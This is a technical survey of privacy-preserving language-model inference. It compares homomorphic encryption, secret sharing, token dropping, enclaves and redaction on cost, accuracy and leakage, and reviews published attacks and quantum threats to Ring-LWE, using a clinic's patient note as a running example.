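The clinic's note about Joan Hebden is short enough to fit in the encrypted part, and the clinic could put it after a long public document, such as the employment rules for pilots. But if the document were a treatment guideline for stiff-person syndrome, the provider could guess the diagnosis from the guideline alone. A long patient history would not fit in 128 tokens, so the clinic would have to decide which parts the provider may read. As with redaction, the provider could read any sensitive detail left in those parts by mistake.

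### Results across twenty systems

In their review *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) counted 20 CKKS-based systems that run a language model from start to finish, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Only 20% of the implementations encrypt the whole prompt and run a standard model without retraining it or replacing its parts. The eight-card run does not meet both conditions because most of its prompt is readable.

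The review found that, in systems that keep the original model, polynomial approximations maintained high accuracy on test tasks for models ranging from BERT-Tiny, one of the smallest language models in use, to Llama 3 8B.

The main obstacle is speed. Al Badawi and colleagues estimate that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference, so a computation that normally takes one second would take nearly three hours. They conclude that CKKS can now handle the non-linear functions and large models but is still impractical for many uses in which a person waits for the answer.

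## What encrypted inference costs in time, traffic and accuracy

An ordinary server running a model with 70 billion parameters generates a token in tens of milliseconds. Under encryption, published times for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters range from about a second to about 28 minutes per token, partly because the methods differ and partly because the teams timed different things.

### Which results a reader can compare

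In October 2026, Das and colleagues published their audit of 62 systems for private inference. They recorded the conditions behind each system's main result on a standard form, then checked all 1,891 possible pairs on eight points. Two results are directly comparable only if the systems:

- protect the same things (the prompt, the weights or both)
- assume the same attackers and the same arrangement of parties
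- run the same kind of model
- alter the model to the same degree
- count the same stages of the work
- divide the cost over requests in the same way
- assume a similar network
- report enough detail for a reader to check the rest.

Two systems' costs can't be compared directly if their measurements differ on even one point, and a missing detail leaves it unclear whether they can be compared. For example, BOLT and BumbleBee both run BERT-base between a user and a provider, and papers often set their times side by side. Their measurements match on six points, but the BOLT paper does not state whether its cost is an average over several requests, and the BumbleBee paper gives the number of communication rounds only for single components.

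Of the 1,891 pairs, 395 ran the same kind of model. Of those, 277 also treated the model the same way, and 58 of these also matched on attackers, protection and cost accounting. Only one pair matched on all eight points. If every missing detail counted as a match, the number would rise to 93.

The only direct comparison in the literature is between two homomorphic systems, NEXUS and Euston, and it exists because Euston's designers re-ran NEXUS for their own paper. Even so, only one of the two papers counts work on the user's device in the total time. *Breaking Euston* (2026) showed that the compression Euston uses to cut its traffic lets the model's owner recover the user's input, so Euston does not keep the prompt private.

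Speedup claims have the same problem. Better cryptography contributed to the gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but all 49 also gained from changes to the model, the batch size, the hardware or the accounting. *LEAF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports cutting the time for one part of BERT-base from 5,378 seconds to 53.4, a hundredfold gain. The older time covers up to 32 texts at once, or 168 seconds each when the batch is full, so a provider with full batches may gain much less. *EncFormer* (2026) takes its competitors' figures from their own papers and calculates its long-distance times from traffic and rounds, which its appendix describes as common practice.

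Das and colleagues filled in their forms by hand, and some entries required judgement. To check the entries, they had a language model extract the same details independently. The model's entries matched theirs in 70% of cases, and after going back to the papers they corrected 4% of their own entries. Looser or stricter labelling did not change the overall result.

Re-running the systems under the same conditions avoids many of these problems. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SoK: Private Transformer-Based Model Inference*, a USENIX Security paper. They sorted 61 systems by method, tested whether they could reproduce earlier results, and re-ran representative systems under standard settings, including long-distance networks. They then used the results to give guidance on trading computation against traffic and accuracy in different deployments.

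### No larger model since 2024

In the audit, the largest model run with conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 (Iron), 7 billion in 2023 (PUMA) and 13 billion in 2024 (Sigma). No system in the audit had run a larger one by July 2026. Public models now exceed a trillion parameters.

Das and colleagues left two larger results out of this count. CryptoMoE runs a model with 16.4 billion parameters but uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. FLUTE runs a 70-billion-parameter model but encrypts only part of the computation. Sigma's 13-billion-parameter result also has a caveat, because its reported time covers only the online phase, after a trusted dealer has prepared the keys.

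### One token at a time

The table gives the audit's figures for one token of output, which takes one pass through the model. The last column is a projection to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| System | Conditions | Time per token, 7–13B | Traffic per token, 7–13B | Projected time, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma | Two parties and a dealer, graphics cards, online phase only | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB | 115 s |
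| PUMA | Three parties on a fast local network, prompt already processed | 164 s | 2.1 GB | 27 min |
| BumbleBee | User and provider, ordinary processors | 832 s | 5.6 GB | 2.3 h |
| NEXUS, 32 queries at once | HE alone, four A100 graphics cards, average per query | 52 s | not given | 7.6 min |
| NEXUS, one query | As above, without the averaging | about 28 min | not given | about 4 h |

Sigma looks fastest because the table leaves out its preparation. Each pass uses up 255 GB of keys for the 7-billion-parameter model and 419 GB for the 13-billion-parameter model. Delivering 255 GB over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 3.6 minutes, while the pass itself takes 23 seconds.

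The 52 seconds per token reported for NEXUS is the total time for a batch of 32 queries divided by 32. Das and colleagues reversed that division and estimate that a user with a single question would wait about 28 minutes for each token.

### A 300-token answer

A letter about Joan Hebden's working hours might run to 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words, so writing it would take roughly 300 times as long as generating one token.

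| System | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee | 69 hours | 1.7 TB |
| PUMA | 14 hours | 630 GB |
| HE on eight graphics cards, at 33 s per token | under 3 hours | encrypted prompt and answer only |
| NEXUS, one query | 5.8 days | not given |

The HE row uses the estimate by Park and colleagues for Llama 2 7B, in which only the last 128 tokens of the prompt are secret. Their later slides give one second per token on newer graphics cards, which would cut the time for the letter to about five minutes. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports under 100 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on a graphics card, or up to 8.3 hours for the letter.

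These rows are not a ranking of the methods, because the setups differ. BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors and involves only the user and the provider. PUMA needs three parties, no two of which may collude, and a network of 20 gigabits per second. If the clinic ran its side of BumbleBee on its own computer, over a line of 100 megabits per second, the traffic alone would take about 37 hours.

Sigma would take 1.9 to 3.2 hours for 300 full passes and use up 77 to 126 TB of keys. Caching earlier tokens would shrink the keys after the first pass, so these are upper estimates.

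Generation takes a lot of computation partly because many HE systems weren't designed for it. Yu, Soto and colleagues point out that earlier systems process a whole prompt at once, which fills their ciphertexts with useful numbers. With a cache, the server processes each new token as a single vector. In Llama 3 8B, that vector has 4,096 numbers, which fill an eighth of the 32,768 slots in a typical ciphertext, and the server performs extra rotations because of the empty slots. Cachemir fills the slots with copies of the vector, arranged so that the server needs fewer rotations. On ordinary processors, it ran 49 times as fast as MOAI and 67 times as fast as THOR, two earlier HE systems.

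### Projecting to 70 billion parameters

For each system in the projection, Das and colleagues assumed that cost grows as a power of the model's size P:

cost ∝ P^β

Sigma's designers had tested several models with 0.124 to 13 billion parameters, so the team could fit β to the data. For key size, β is 0.72. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters multiplies P by 5.4 and key size by 5.4^0.72, or about 3.4, so the keys for each pass would grow from 419 GB to about 1.4 TB. Delivering them would take about 20 minutes, while the pass itself would take under two. As a test, the team fitted the formula to the three smaller models, and its predictions for the 13-billion-parameter model were within 8% for time, traffic and key size.

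Because PUMA and BumbleBee each provided data on only one large model, the team assumed that time grows in proportion to size, so ten times the parameters take ten times as long. At that rate, the 300-token letter would take five to six days with PUMA and 29 days with BumbleBee. If time instead grew as size raised to a power β between 0.8 and 1.2, PUMA's 27 minutes per token would become 17 to 43 minutes, which does not change the conclusion.

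The projections are most useful for estimating scale, because they cannot account for sudden changes such as a model that no longer fits in memory or a better way of packing ciphertexts. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues put private inference at three to five orders of magnitude above ordinary inference, consistent with the factor of 10,000 that Al Badawi and colleagues estimated for HE.

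### Classifying one short text

Many tasks need only a label, such as whether a note is urgent. A classifier like BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters, produces one in a single pass. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compares Sigma, the HE system NEXUS and an optimised version of CrypTen on machines of the same type, each with one Nvidia A6000 graphics card. CrypTen uses secret sharing and converts numbers to binary digits for comparisons. The times are in seconds for one text of 128 tokens.

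| Network | Sigma, online phase only | Sigma with preparation | CrypTen with preparation | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same building, 1 GB/s | 2.3 | 24 | 9.1 | 149 |
| Long distance, 1 GB/s | 34 | 55 | 187 | 149 |
| Long distance, 70 MB/s | 47 | 301 | 243 | 149 |

Secret sharing is much faster than homomorphic encryption (HE) when the machines are close together. When a round trip takes 70 milliseconds, CrypTen spends most of its time waiting for messages. If bandwidth is also low, Sigma is slower than HE once its preparation time is counted. HE takes the same time on every network.

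Some of the times in the table are estimates. The team ran both parties on one machine and calculated the network delays from the rounds and traffic. The largest layer of BERT-base would need about 112 GB of graphics memory under HE, more than the card has, so the team extrapolated its time from a smaller layer. The team also used slower HE software than that of You and colleagues, which has run BERT-base in about 25 seconds on one card.

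Ma and colleagues report that BERT-base takes 3.36 seconds on a local network and 9.94 seconds over a long distance with FuseFSS, compared with 3.99 and 11.12 seconds with Sigma. Their long-distance time for Sigma is a third or less of what Huang and colleagues found for the same model and text length, but the two teams used different machines and network assumptions.

Costs in money follow a different pattern from running times. Huang and colleagues estimate that a cloud machine with one graphics card costs about $0.001 a second, so 149 seconds of HE costs about 15 cents. Sigma needs roughly 17 GB of keys for each text. At the team's figure of $0.02 per gigabyte for Amazon's fast links, sending the keys costs about 34 cents, before the charge for the link itself. Preparing the keys overnight shortens the user's wait but does not reduce this cost.

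### Two losses of accuracy

Encrypted inference can give worse answers because it approximates softmax and GELU, or because the user has to settle for a smaller model. So far, the approximations have reduced accuracy only slightly. For BERT-base, Huang and colleagues cite a loss of 0.20% to 0.40% with NEXUS and a negligible loss with secret sharing. Ma and colleagues matched the accuracy of the original BERT and GPT-style models.

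Those results apply to careful approximations of an unchanged model. Of the audited systems, 40 approximate the original functions, 14 change the model and seven keep it exact. Changing the model can reduce accuracy far more, as it did when swapping the normalisation step lowered BERT's grammar score.

Small errors may also matter more in a long answer than in a classification. If the encrypted model picks a different token from the original once in 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one difference over 300 tokens is about 26%, and everything after the first difference may change too. The new wording may be just as good, but classification accuracy does not measure that.

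The greater loss usually comes from using a smaller model. In Zhan and colleagues' test of PRISM, answers from a small model on a laptop scored about three points lower on a ten-point scale than answers from the unprotected cloud model. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters may do better than the laptop model, but a user who wants a frontier model's advice on stiff-person syndrome cannot yet get it under full encryption.

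Many users could also run a model the size of Llama 2 7B themselves. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 14 GB, so it fits on one of the eight RTX 4090 cards that Park and colleagues used to run it encrypted.

### What cuts the cost, and what each shortcut gives up

**Batching** spreads the waiting time over many requests. On the fastest long-distance network that Huang and colleagues considered, processing 128 texts together instead of one raised CrypTen's throughput on BERT-base by a factor of 51. Sigma's throughput rose by a factor of 25, or 6.4 with preparation included, because every text needs its own keys. Batching suits a clinic that classifies a day's notes overnight, but not someone waiting for a reply.

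**Preparing keys in advance** speeds up inference only while the stock of keys lasts. In a simulation with a small image model, Orca, a system closely related to Sigma, handled about six requests a second with keys in stock and 0.4 without. When the stock was too small, some requests waited over 300 seconds.

**Token dropping** removes the less important tokens partway through the model, so that later steps have less to process. Ordinary systems do this after attention, because the matrix multiplications that follow take 73% of the time in BERT-base. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SecDTD* that under encryption those steps take only 34%, while earlier steps such as softmax take much longer. SecDTD therefore drops tokens before softmax. Cutting a text from 128 tokens to 64 reduces the attention scores in each head from 16,384 to 4,096.

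The parties score each token under encryption, find the median score without revealing any of the scores, and drop the half of the tokens below it. SecDTD finds the median up to 16.9 times as fast as the sorting method in an earlier system. Across eight sets of language tests, it made BERT-base up to 4.47 times as fast without losing accuracy.

Some versions of token dropping leak information. CipherPrune, an earlier method, drops every token that scores below a fixed threshold, so the number left depends on the text. The contents stay hidden, but Cai and colleagues warn that the pattern of these numbers can identify a text. A provider could recognise a note that the clinic sent twice, or run guesses through its own model to see which produce the same pattern. SecDTD avoids this by always dropping half the tokens, even when a text needs all of them. In Joan's short note, the dropped half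 might include her salary. The tests used classification, where the gist of a text is often enough.

**Routing** sends easy requests to a smaller model. SecureRouter, described in Help Net Security's *Researchers build an encrypted routing layer for private AI inference*, chooses among models of 4.4 million to 340 million parameters without decrypting the request. It was 1.53 times as fast on average as always using the large model, and 1.95 times as fast as SecFormer, an earlier system with one fixed model. Choosing the model adds about 4 seconds and 1.86 GB of traffic, roughly as much as running the smallest model.

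On most tasks, routing changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, but it caused a noticeable drop on one grammar task. Routing may also reveal how easy a request is. The system hides which model it chose, but easy requests save time only by using less computation, and whoever runs the servers can see how long the computation took.

**Speculative decoding** reduces the number of passes. A small model drafts several tokens, and the encrypted model checks them in one pass and keeps those it would have generated. Das and colleagues mention private systems that use this method. If each pass yielded five tokens on average, a 300-token answer would need 60 passes, and PUMA's 14 hours would fall to about 2.7. The real saving would be smaller because checking several tokens takes more traffic than generating one.

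The user's device has to do the drafting, because the provider could read a draft made on its server. The device must therefore hold a second model and stay connected. Whoever runs the encrypted model may also see how many drafted tokens are accepted at each check, which roughly indicates how predictable the text is. Routine phrases in the clinic's letter would be accepted easily, while advice about a rare disease would need more passes.

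**Partial encryption** gives up some protection. FLUTE uses it to scale to models with 70 billion parameters. If the unencrypted part includes the model's hidden states, a provider that knows the weights may be able to recover the prompt from them, as Nikolaou and colleagues did. Encrypting only the end of the prompt, as Park and colleagues do, sets a clearer boundary because the user chooses what stays readable.

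**Faster hardware** requires no such concession, but it helps some methods more than others. Huang and colleagues expect processors to keep improving faster than long-distance networks, whose delays depend partly on distance, and this favours HE. In their projections, HE would still be slower than Sigma's online phase even if computing speed rose a hundredfold relative to the network. But with the keys included, Sigma would soon become the slowest of the three methods.

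## What the cryptographic guarantee covers and what it assumes

Encrypted inference is thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, but it comes with a mathematical proof about what the server can learn. The server's view is everything it receives and computes while the model runs. The proof shows that someone who knows only public facts, such as the length of the prompt, could generate a fake view that the server cannot distinguish from the real one. The real view therefore gives the server no information about the prompt beyond those public facts.

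The clinic's software split the number 7 into 63 and 44. Party B sees 44, and its view is easy to invent because any random number from 0 to 99 would look just as genuine. Under homomorphic encryption (HE), the invented view contains encryptions of zero. The HE proof assumes that the server has limited computing time, because with unlimited time it could try every key.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, which describes the Talaria system, uses an equivalent definition. If two prompts have the same length and lead to answers of the same length, the provider must not be able to tell which one it processed. Character-level noise at ε = 5.5 fails this test when one prompt names Hebden and the other Taylor, whereas ciphertexts do not help the provider tell them apart.

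### Length, timing and the answer

The provider still knows which customer sent a request and when. It also sees the length of the prompt and usually of the answer, both of which Talaria's definition treats as public. The length of an answer can reveal what it says. For example, if the clinic asks whether a note shows signs of abuse and wants an explanation only if it does, the provider can infer a yes when the model makes 80 passes instead of one.

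The device can hide the difference by padding every prompt to the same length and always requesting the same number of tokens, but the extra tokens take as much computation as real ones. If Joan Hebden's note has 50 tokens, padding it to 128 multiplies the number of attention scores by about 6.5. Hiding the answer to the question about abuse would take 80 passes through the model every time.

The provider learns little from the server's running time beyond the prompt's length if the server performs the same operations for every prompt of that length. With shortcuts such as routing, the operations vary between prompts of the same length, so the running time can reveal more. If the user's device picks each token, the provider also sees how quickly the device responds.

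The provider has a matching guarantee that the user learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal. Answers can reveal a lot if they include the score for every vocabulary entry. In Llama 3 8B, the last step multiplies a hidden state of 4,096 numbers by a fixed matrix to get about 128,000 scores, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns. A user who collects 4,096 independent lists, about 14 letters of 300 tokens, can recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates. Encryption cannot prevent this, because the protocol delivers the scores as its output, but returning only the chosen token does.

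Users of CKKS, the usual HE scheme for language models, can also reveal their own key by sharing raw decrypted numbers. In the toy version, the device decrypts the pair (4,321, 255) to 502, or 5.02 after scaling. If the user publishes 5.02, anyone with the ciphertext can solve 4,321 × key + 255 = 502, wrapping at 10,000, for the only possible key, 7. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio described this attack in 2021. Sharing a text answer is safe because it does not contain the exact error, but software that shares raw decrypted numbers should add fresh noise to them.

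### Parties that break the rules

Most published systems assume semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol. If Party B instead adds 1 to its share of 7, changing the share from 44 to 45, the parties multiply 8 by 5 and get 40 instead of 35. Neither Party A nor the clinic can detect the change, and the letter may contain the wrong salary.

A cheating party can also use errors to learn secrets. When the parties compute GELU, hidden bits select which piece of the curve applies. An error that Party B adds to one piece changes the answer only if that piece was selected. If the clinic then complains about a garbled answer or sends the note again, Party B learns that the piece was selected, and therefore roughly how large the hidden value was.

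The standard defence against tampering gives every secret a tag, which is the secret multiplied by a hidden check number. During preparation, the parties receive shares of the check number and of each tag. If the check number is 9, a secret of 7 has the tag 63. If Party B changes the 7 to 8, the tag should become 72, but Party B cannot correct it without knowing the 9. The parties check the tags before they reveal the answer.

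Tags roughly double the arithmetic on shares, and each multiplication triple needs its own tags. Comparisons and table lookups need further checks. Mosformer, a 2025 three-party system by Cheng and colleagues, builds such checks into function secret sharing. On BERT and GPT-2, they report an online phase about as fast as those of semi-honest systems, but this excludes preparation time.

Even these checks do not stop a provider from supplying the weights of a smaller, cheaper model than the one the user paid for. The protocol guarantees that the parties compute correctly on their inputs, and the weights are the provider's input.

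### Finding a second server

Systems such as PUMA and FuseFSS also need operators that will not pool their shares. A rival cloud company, a university or a public agency could run the second server. A hospital association would suit the clinic, because its members already have reasons to trust it.

The operators might have to rent space in the same building to keep the delay between their machines short, and one landlord would then control physical access to both sets of machines. If both operate in one country, one court could order them to hand over their shares. The provider would probably pay the second operator, giving it a reason to cooperate with the provider.

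The protocol can't detect collusion between the servers. If both servers keep their shares, they can combine them years later, and so can a thief who breaks into both. Tags don't help because they only detect altered numbers, and colluding servers don't need to alter any. The operators can promise to delete shares after each request, but the user can't check that they did. Systems in which the user's device is one of the two parties, such as BumbleBee, avoid this problem.

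### Hiding the choice of expert

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. An ordinary server saves work by running only the chosen experts.

Running only the chosen expert in a mixture-of-experts model leaks information when the server multiplies readable weights by encrypted data, because the server has to know which expert was chosen. With eight experts, each choice can reveal up to three bits of information about a token, and identifying one entry in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits. In principle, the choices in six layers could be enough to identify the token. Running every expert and discarding the unwanted results hides the choice, but it requires the extra computation that the design was meant to avoid.

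Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecMoE*, hide the choice by selecting the expert's weights under encryption, before doing the main computation:

1. The user's device and the server compare the router's scores on secret shares. They end up with shares of a list that has a 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others.
2. The device encrypts its share of the list and sends it to the server, which adds its own share.
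3. The server multiplies each expert's weights by the matching encrypted entry and adds up the results.
4. The server multiplies the encrypted weights by the encrypted hidden state, subtracts a random mask and returns the result.

If three experts have the weights 5, 8 and 3 and the list is 0, 1, 0, the sum is 8. The server holds an encryption of 8 and has performed the same operations as it would for any other choice. It must still go through every expert's weights in step 3, but it can do so without exchanging messages. Step 4 multiplies two encrypted values, which takes more work than multiplying by an unencrypted weight, but the team judges this extra work small compared with running all the other experts.

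SecMoE treats GELU the same way: it first selects the coefficients for the right piece of the curve, then evaluates a single polynomial. In tests with two models and five different expert counts, it was 1.3 to 3.8 times as fast as the best earlier protocols and sent 1.8 to 7.1 times less data. A model 63 times as large took 15.2 times as long. The tests used one expert per token, so a model that uses several would need more computation. The protocol assumes semi-honest parties.

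### Shuffled and scrambled data

Several faster schemes let the server see a disguised version of the model's internal numbers. STIP, PermLLM and Centaur disguise them by shuffling their order. Shuffling the weights the same way preserves the result. For example, multiplying the hidden state (5, 6) by the weights (1, 2) gives 17, as does multiplying (6, 5) by (2, 1). GELU acts on each number separately, so it also works on shuffled data. The server can therefore run the non-linear steps, which are slow under secure computation, at ordinary speed.

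But a shuffled row still contains the same numbers. An attacker with the model's weights can compute the row for each candidate token, sort the numbers in both rows, and compare them. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues report in *Cascade* that their version of this attack broke all three schemes. Like Nikolaou and colleagues' attack on readable hidden states, it works because different prompts practically never lead to the same state.

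Equivariant Encryption, from the company Nesa, transforms the model in advance so that the server processes scrambled tokens. In *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the transformed Llama 3.1 8B took 9% longer than the original on single requests and the same time in batches of 256. Its confidence scores were practically identical to the original's, but the similarity was only 92% and 88% for two BERT models.

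A fixed scrambling of tokens keeps common tokens common, which can help an attacker work it out without trying every possibility. The argument for the scheme's security is that a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has far too many possible scramblings to try. But letter-substitution ciphers have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and people solve them by hand using letter frequencies. An attacker can also check a guess by decoding a prompt, running the original model on it and comparing the answers. Buban and colleagues describe attacks that use word frequencies and step-by-step improvement, and argue that a large vocabulary makes them difficult. They benchmarked speed and output similarity, but not resistance to these attacks.

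The scheme also needs a trusted place to transform the model. It could hide the clinic's prompts from rented machines, but not from a provider that transformed the model and kept the key.

### Splitting up the tokens

After breaking the shuffled schemes, Thomas and colleagues proposed Cascade, which gives each machine the hidden states of only some tokens. A machine might hold the states of tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8. To match the state at token 7, an attacker with those states has to guess all five tokens from 3 to 7 together. With the 256,000-entry vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2 2B, this takes up to 10²⁷ runs of the model, or about 30 billion years at a billion runs per second.

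Attention compares every pair of tokens, so Cascade uses additional machines that receive the queries of one group of tokens and the keys of another. These machines would get data from twice as many tokens as the other machines, so Cascade divides the groups further for this step. Cascade ran BERT-base on 128 tokens in 0.74 seconds using 18 machines, compared with 34 seconds for PUMA and 0.09 seconds without protection.

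The team also trained a model to fill in the missing tokens from one machine's hidden states. On a scale of text overlap from 0 to 1, it scored 0.70 when each machine held every fourth token, and 0.22 when each held runs of eight tokens out of every 64. Even a low average score can hide a serious leak, because the machines effectively hold the tokens at the start of the model, and a run of eight is long enough to contain "Joan Hebden" or "stiff-person syndrome". Thomas and colleagues do not claim provable security, and the 18 machines must not collude.

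### Discarding detail before sending it

In split inference, another defence is to alter the hidden states before they leave the device. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026) show in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* why many such alterations fail. If a fixed alteration never turns two different states into the same one, the altered state contains exactly as much information about the prompt as the original.

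Their experiments show that a defense can look stronger than it is when tested only against the attacker it was trained to resist. When they trained small corrections to the hidden states against one attacker, the share of tokens it recovered fell to about 50%. A new attacker, trained afterwards on the corrected states, recovered more than 85%.

The paper's own method compresses each state into a much shorter list of numbers, for example 512 instead of 4,096, which permanently removes information. Rare words take the most information to represent, so the method mostly loses those. It cut the recovery of sensitive tokens by 15% to 35% and added less than 9% to the delay. Much of the sensitive text therefore remains recoverable. The cloud model loses the same information as the attacker, so if "stiff-person" disappears, the advice can no longer be specific to the disorder.

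### Masks from an enclave

Talaria adds random masks, as secret sharing does, but relies on an enclave in the provider's data centre to apply them. The enclave computes softmax and the other steps that don't need the weights. For each multiplication by the weights, it adds a mask to the hidden state, sends the sum to ordinary graphics cards and removes the mask's effect from the result. The answer is identical to the original model's. In the paper's tests, the share of tokens that existing attacks recovered fell from over 97.5% to 1.34% on average.

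The enclave needs the product of a mask and the weights to remove the mask's effect, but it must not know the weights. The provider therefore multiplies a fixed set of public rows by the weights in advance, and the enclave builds every mask as a random mixture of those rows.

This construction can leak information about the hidden state. For example, suppose the hidden state is (5, 6) and the only public row is (1, 2). The enclave picks the random number 10, which makes the mask (10, 20), and sends (15, 26). The provider doubles the first number and subtracts the second to get 4, the same result the true state gives, since 2 × 5 − 6 = 4. Every possible mask is a multiple of (1, 2), so it cancels out in this calculation.

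Each mask is a mixture of public rows, and the published formula uses fewer rows than the hidden state has numbers, so some combinations of each state's numbers are never masked. A provider could compare these with the same combinations for every vocabulary entry. The paper's limit on what an observer can learn assumes that the numbers in a mask are independent, but in such a mixture they are not. Using as many rows as the state has numbers would fix this, but the products would then reveal the weights. The 1.34% figure is for existing attacks, and one designed for this mask could do much better.

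### The mathematics underneath

Cryptographic systems with full proofs still depend on certain mathematical problems being hard.

| Part of the system | What its secrecy depends on |
|---|---|
| Secret shares | Random numbers, which parties often generate from short seeds with a cipher such as AES |
| Function secret sharing | The same kind of generator |
| Oblivious transfer | Public-key cryptography for the setup, and in BumbleBee a problem called learning parity with noise |
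| HE | Learning with errors over rings (Ring-LWE) |
| Connections between the machines | Elliptic curves or RSA, and increasingly the post-quantum standard ML-KEM |

Learning with errors is the problem of recovering a secret key from many equations that each contain a small random error, like the 2 in the toy version of CKKS. The ring version uses equations with a regular structure, which makes it practical to pack 32,768 values into one ciphertext but might also help an attacker.

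On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks Ring-LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers whom the company had briefed, says the attack covers some versions of the problem. Against the smallest settings of the US post-quantum standards, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than older attacks. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson wrote that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, but called the attack impractical.

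The result concerns how security grows with the ring's degree n, the length of its basic lists of numbers. With the older attacks, doubling n roughly doubles the exponent in the number of steps an attack needs. With the new attack, the exponent grows with the square of log n, so going from 32,768 to 65,536 raises it by about 14%, ignoring constants. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024, much smaller than the attack requires. According to CIRG, ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security by adding components.

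HE scales differently. CKKS systems for language models use a degree of 65,536 and raise n to allow more multiplications. Aaronson points out, in a later addition quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that the computation the attack needs also grows very quickly with the number of components. CKKS uses only one component, so it gets the least protection from this growth. CIRG estimates the computation needed to attack the standards, not HE. Ryan adds that the sizes of the errors and the wrap-around limit strongly affect whether an attack works. Cryptographers would need to work out the attack's effect on CKKS separately.

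No existing quantum computer could run the attack, and CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack using conventional computers. But a provider can store ciphertexts until an attack becomes practical, and Joan's diagnosis will still be sensitive in 20 years. A single share made from truly random numbers will never reveal anything, however powerful computers become.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI also announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They did not mention HE or secure multiparty computation, so the announcement is not evidence that either is broken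 or safe. The assurance about the standards does not automatically apply to HE, which uses related mathematics but very different settings.

The announcement could still matter for encrypted inference because the machines communicate over the internet. If the clinic sends one share to each of two servers, an eavesdropper who records both connections and later breaks their encryption can add the shares and read the note. The clinic should therefore check that both connections use post-quantum key exchange, which Ryan says most web servers and browsers now support. CIRG recommends combining post-quantum key exchange with a scheme based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

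## Choosing a method for a given job

Researchers usually test redaction, noise and encryption on different texts and against different attackers, so their published results rarely help a user choose between them. In April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues tested eight techniques on the same set of prompts. These included running the model on the user's own machine and running it in the cloud inside an enclave, which are both alternatives to all three methods.

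### Eight techniques, one set of prompts

Agyemang and colleagues generated 1,300 artificial prompts from templates and marked 4,014 sensitive passages in them. Of these, 500 were prose full of names and numbers, 300 were configuration files with passwords and keys, and 300 were program code. The other 200 described a person or organisation without giving a name, for example a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor.

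The team fully tested only four techniques: answering on the user's machine, redacting, rewriting the prompt with a small local model, and adding light noise. They simulated split inference, homomorphic encryption (HE) and secure multiparty computation (MPC). For enclaves, they recorded only what leaves the device. The table gives the percentage of marked passages that reached the cloud, either whole or as a fragment of at least four characters.

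| Technique | Personal details | Passwords and keys | Implied identity | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| Redaction and light noise | 17.6% | 30.3% | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| Redaction and rewriting | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Easy prompts stay local, the rest go unprotected | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| Easy prompts stay local, redaction and rewriting for the rest | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

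The 0.6% in the bottom row is low mostly because the local model kept 94% of the prompts with personal details on the device. Only 28 of the 500 went to the cloud. They contained about 123 marked passages, and about 12 of those, or one in ten, leaked. Only 38% of the code prompts stayed local, and about half of the marked passages in the code prompts sent to the cloud leaked.

The noise made little difference because the software replaced only about 1.8% of the eligible words at the study's setting of ε = 4. The results therefore don't apply to the heavier noise that other teams have tested.

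Redaction took 14 to 28 milliseconds, while rewriting a prompt or deciding whether it could stay local took roughly 1.7 to 2.6 seconds. The easiest improvement was adding a single pattern that matches the format of employee numbers, which cut their leak rate from 79.8% to zero. A clinic could add a similar pattern for its record numbers.

Searching for copied text is a poor test of implied identity, so the team used a small model to check whether 20 of the altered prompts still pointed to the same person or organisation. By the model's classification, 19 still did after redaction and all 20 did after rewriting. The team's decision rule gives the combined method a leak rate of at most 0.5% on implied identity, but that figure counts only exact copies, so it is not a reliable guide to this risk.

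In a test of usefulness, a model with 4 billion parameters answered the original and redacted versions of each prompt, then picked the better answer. It chose the answer to the unredacted prompt 78% of the time for personal details and 80% for passwords and keys, with 50 prompts in each group. A different small model, acting as judge, chose the answer to the unredacted prompt in 15 of 20 cases.

Agyemang and colleagues call this loss in quality modest. If redaction did no harm, though, the judge would pick each version about half the time, and the redacted version lost by almost four to one. The test doesn't show how much worse the losing answers were. Small models may also mishandle placeholders that a large cloud model would handle easily, and a judge may mark down an answer for containing them even though the user's software would later restore the names.

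### A model on the user's own machine

A local model needs no detector and no ε, and the provider receives nothing. But its output is worse, and the user needs hardware that can run it. In the PRISM tests, a small model on a laptop scored 5.09 out of 10, compared with 8.14 for the unprotected cloud model.

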